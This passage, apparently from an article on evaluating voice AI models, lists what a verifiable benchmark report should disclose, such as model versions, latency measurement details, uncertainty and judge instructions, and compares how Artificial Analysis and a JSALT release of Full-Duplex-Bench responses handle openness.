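Most of the problems in the May table came to light because Thinking Machines Lab added footnotes about the background model, the borrowed accuracy scores and the mismatched reasoning setting. A report that others can check should give:

- the exact model version and reasoning setting behind each number, the date of the test and who ran it;
- whether a background model was on for each column, which one it was, and how long callers waited for its answer;
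- the questions or clips used to measure latency, where the clock started and stopped, the server region, the turn detector's settings, and the treatment of early and missing replies;
- the median and a high percentile for latency, not only the mean;
- each overlap scenario's score, with the number of clips and repeat runs, so that readers can remove scenarios that don't apply to them;
- the uncertainty of each score, and which results are missing and why;
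- the weights, the conversion to a common scale and the size of difference that counts as a tie, if the report combines or eliminates systems;
- the instructions given to any automated judge.

Artificial Analysis covers several of these well. It publishes the full instructions for the two judges that determine task success, the formula for its confidence intervals, its rules for publishing a rating and a history of changes to the index. It doesn't publish participants' recordings, which protects their privacy but prevents outsiders from hearing how a call went.

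Tests with recorded audio can be more open. JSALT provides 7,997 model responses, from eleven runs on all 727 clips of Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0. Anyone who disagrees with the rule that counts early replies as zero can apply a different one to these responses without paying to run the models again. The collection does not include the original recordings of real people, which researchers have to request from the benchmark's creators.
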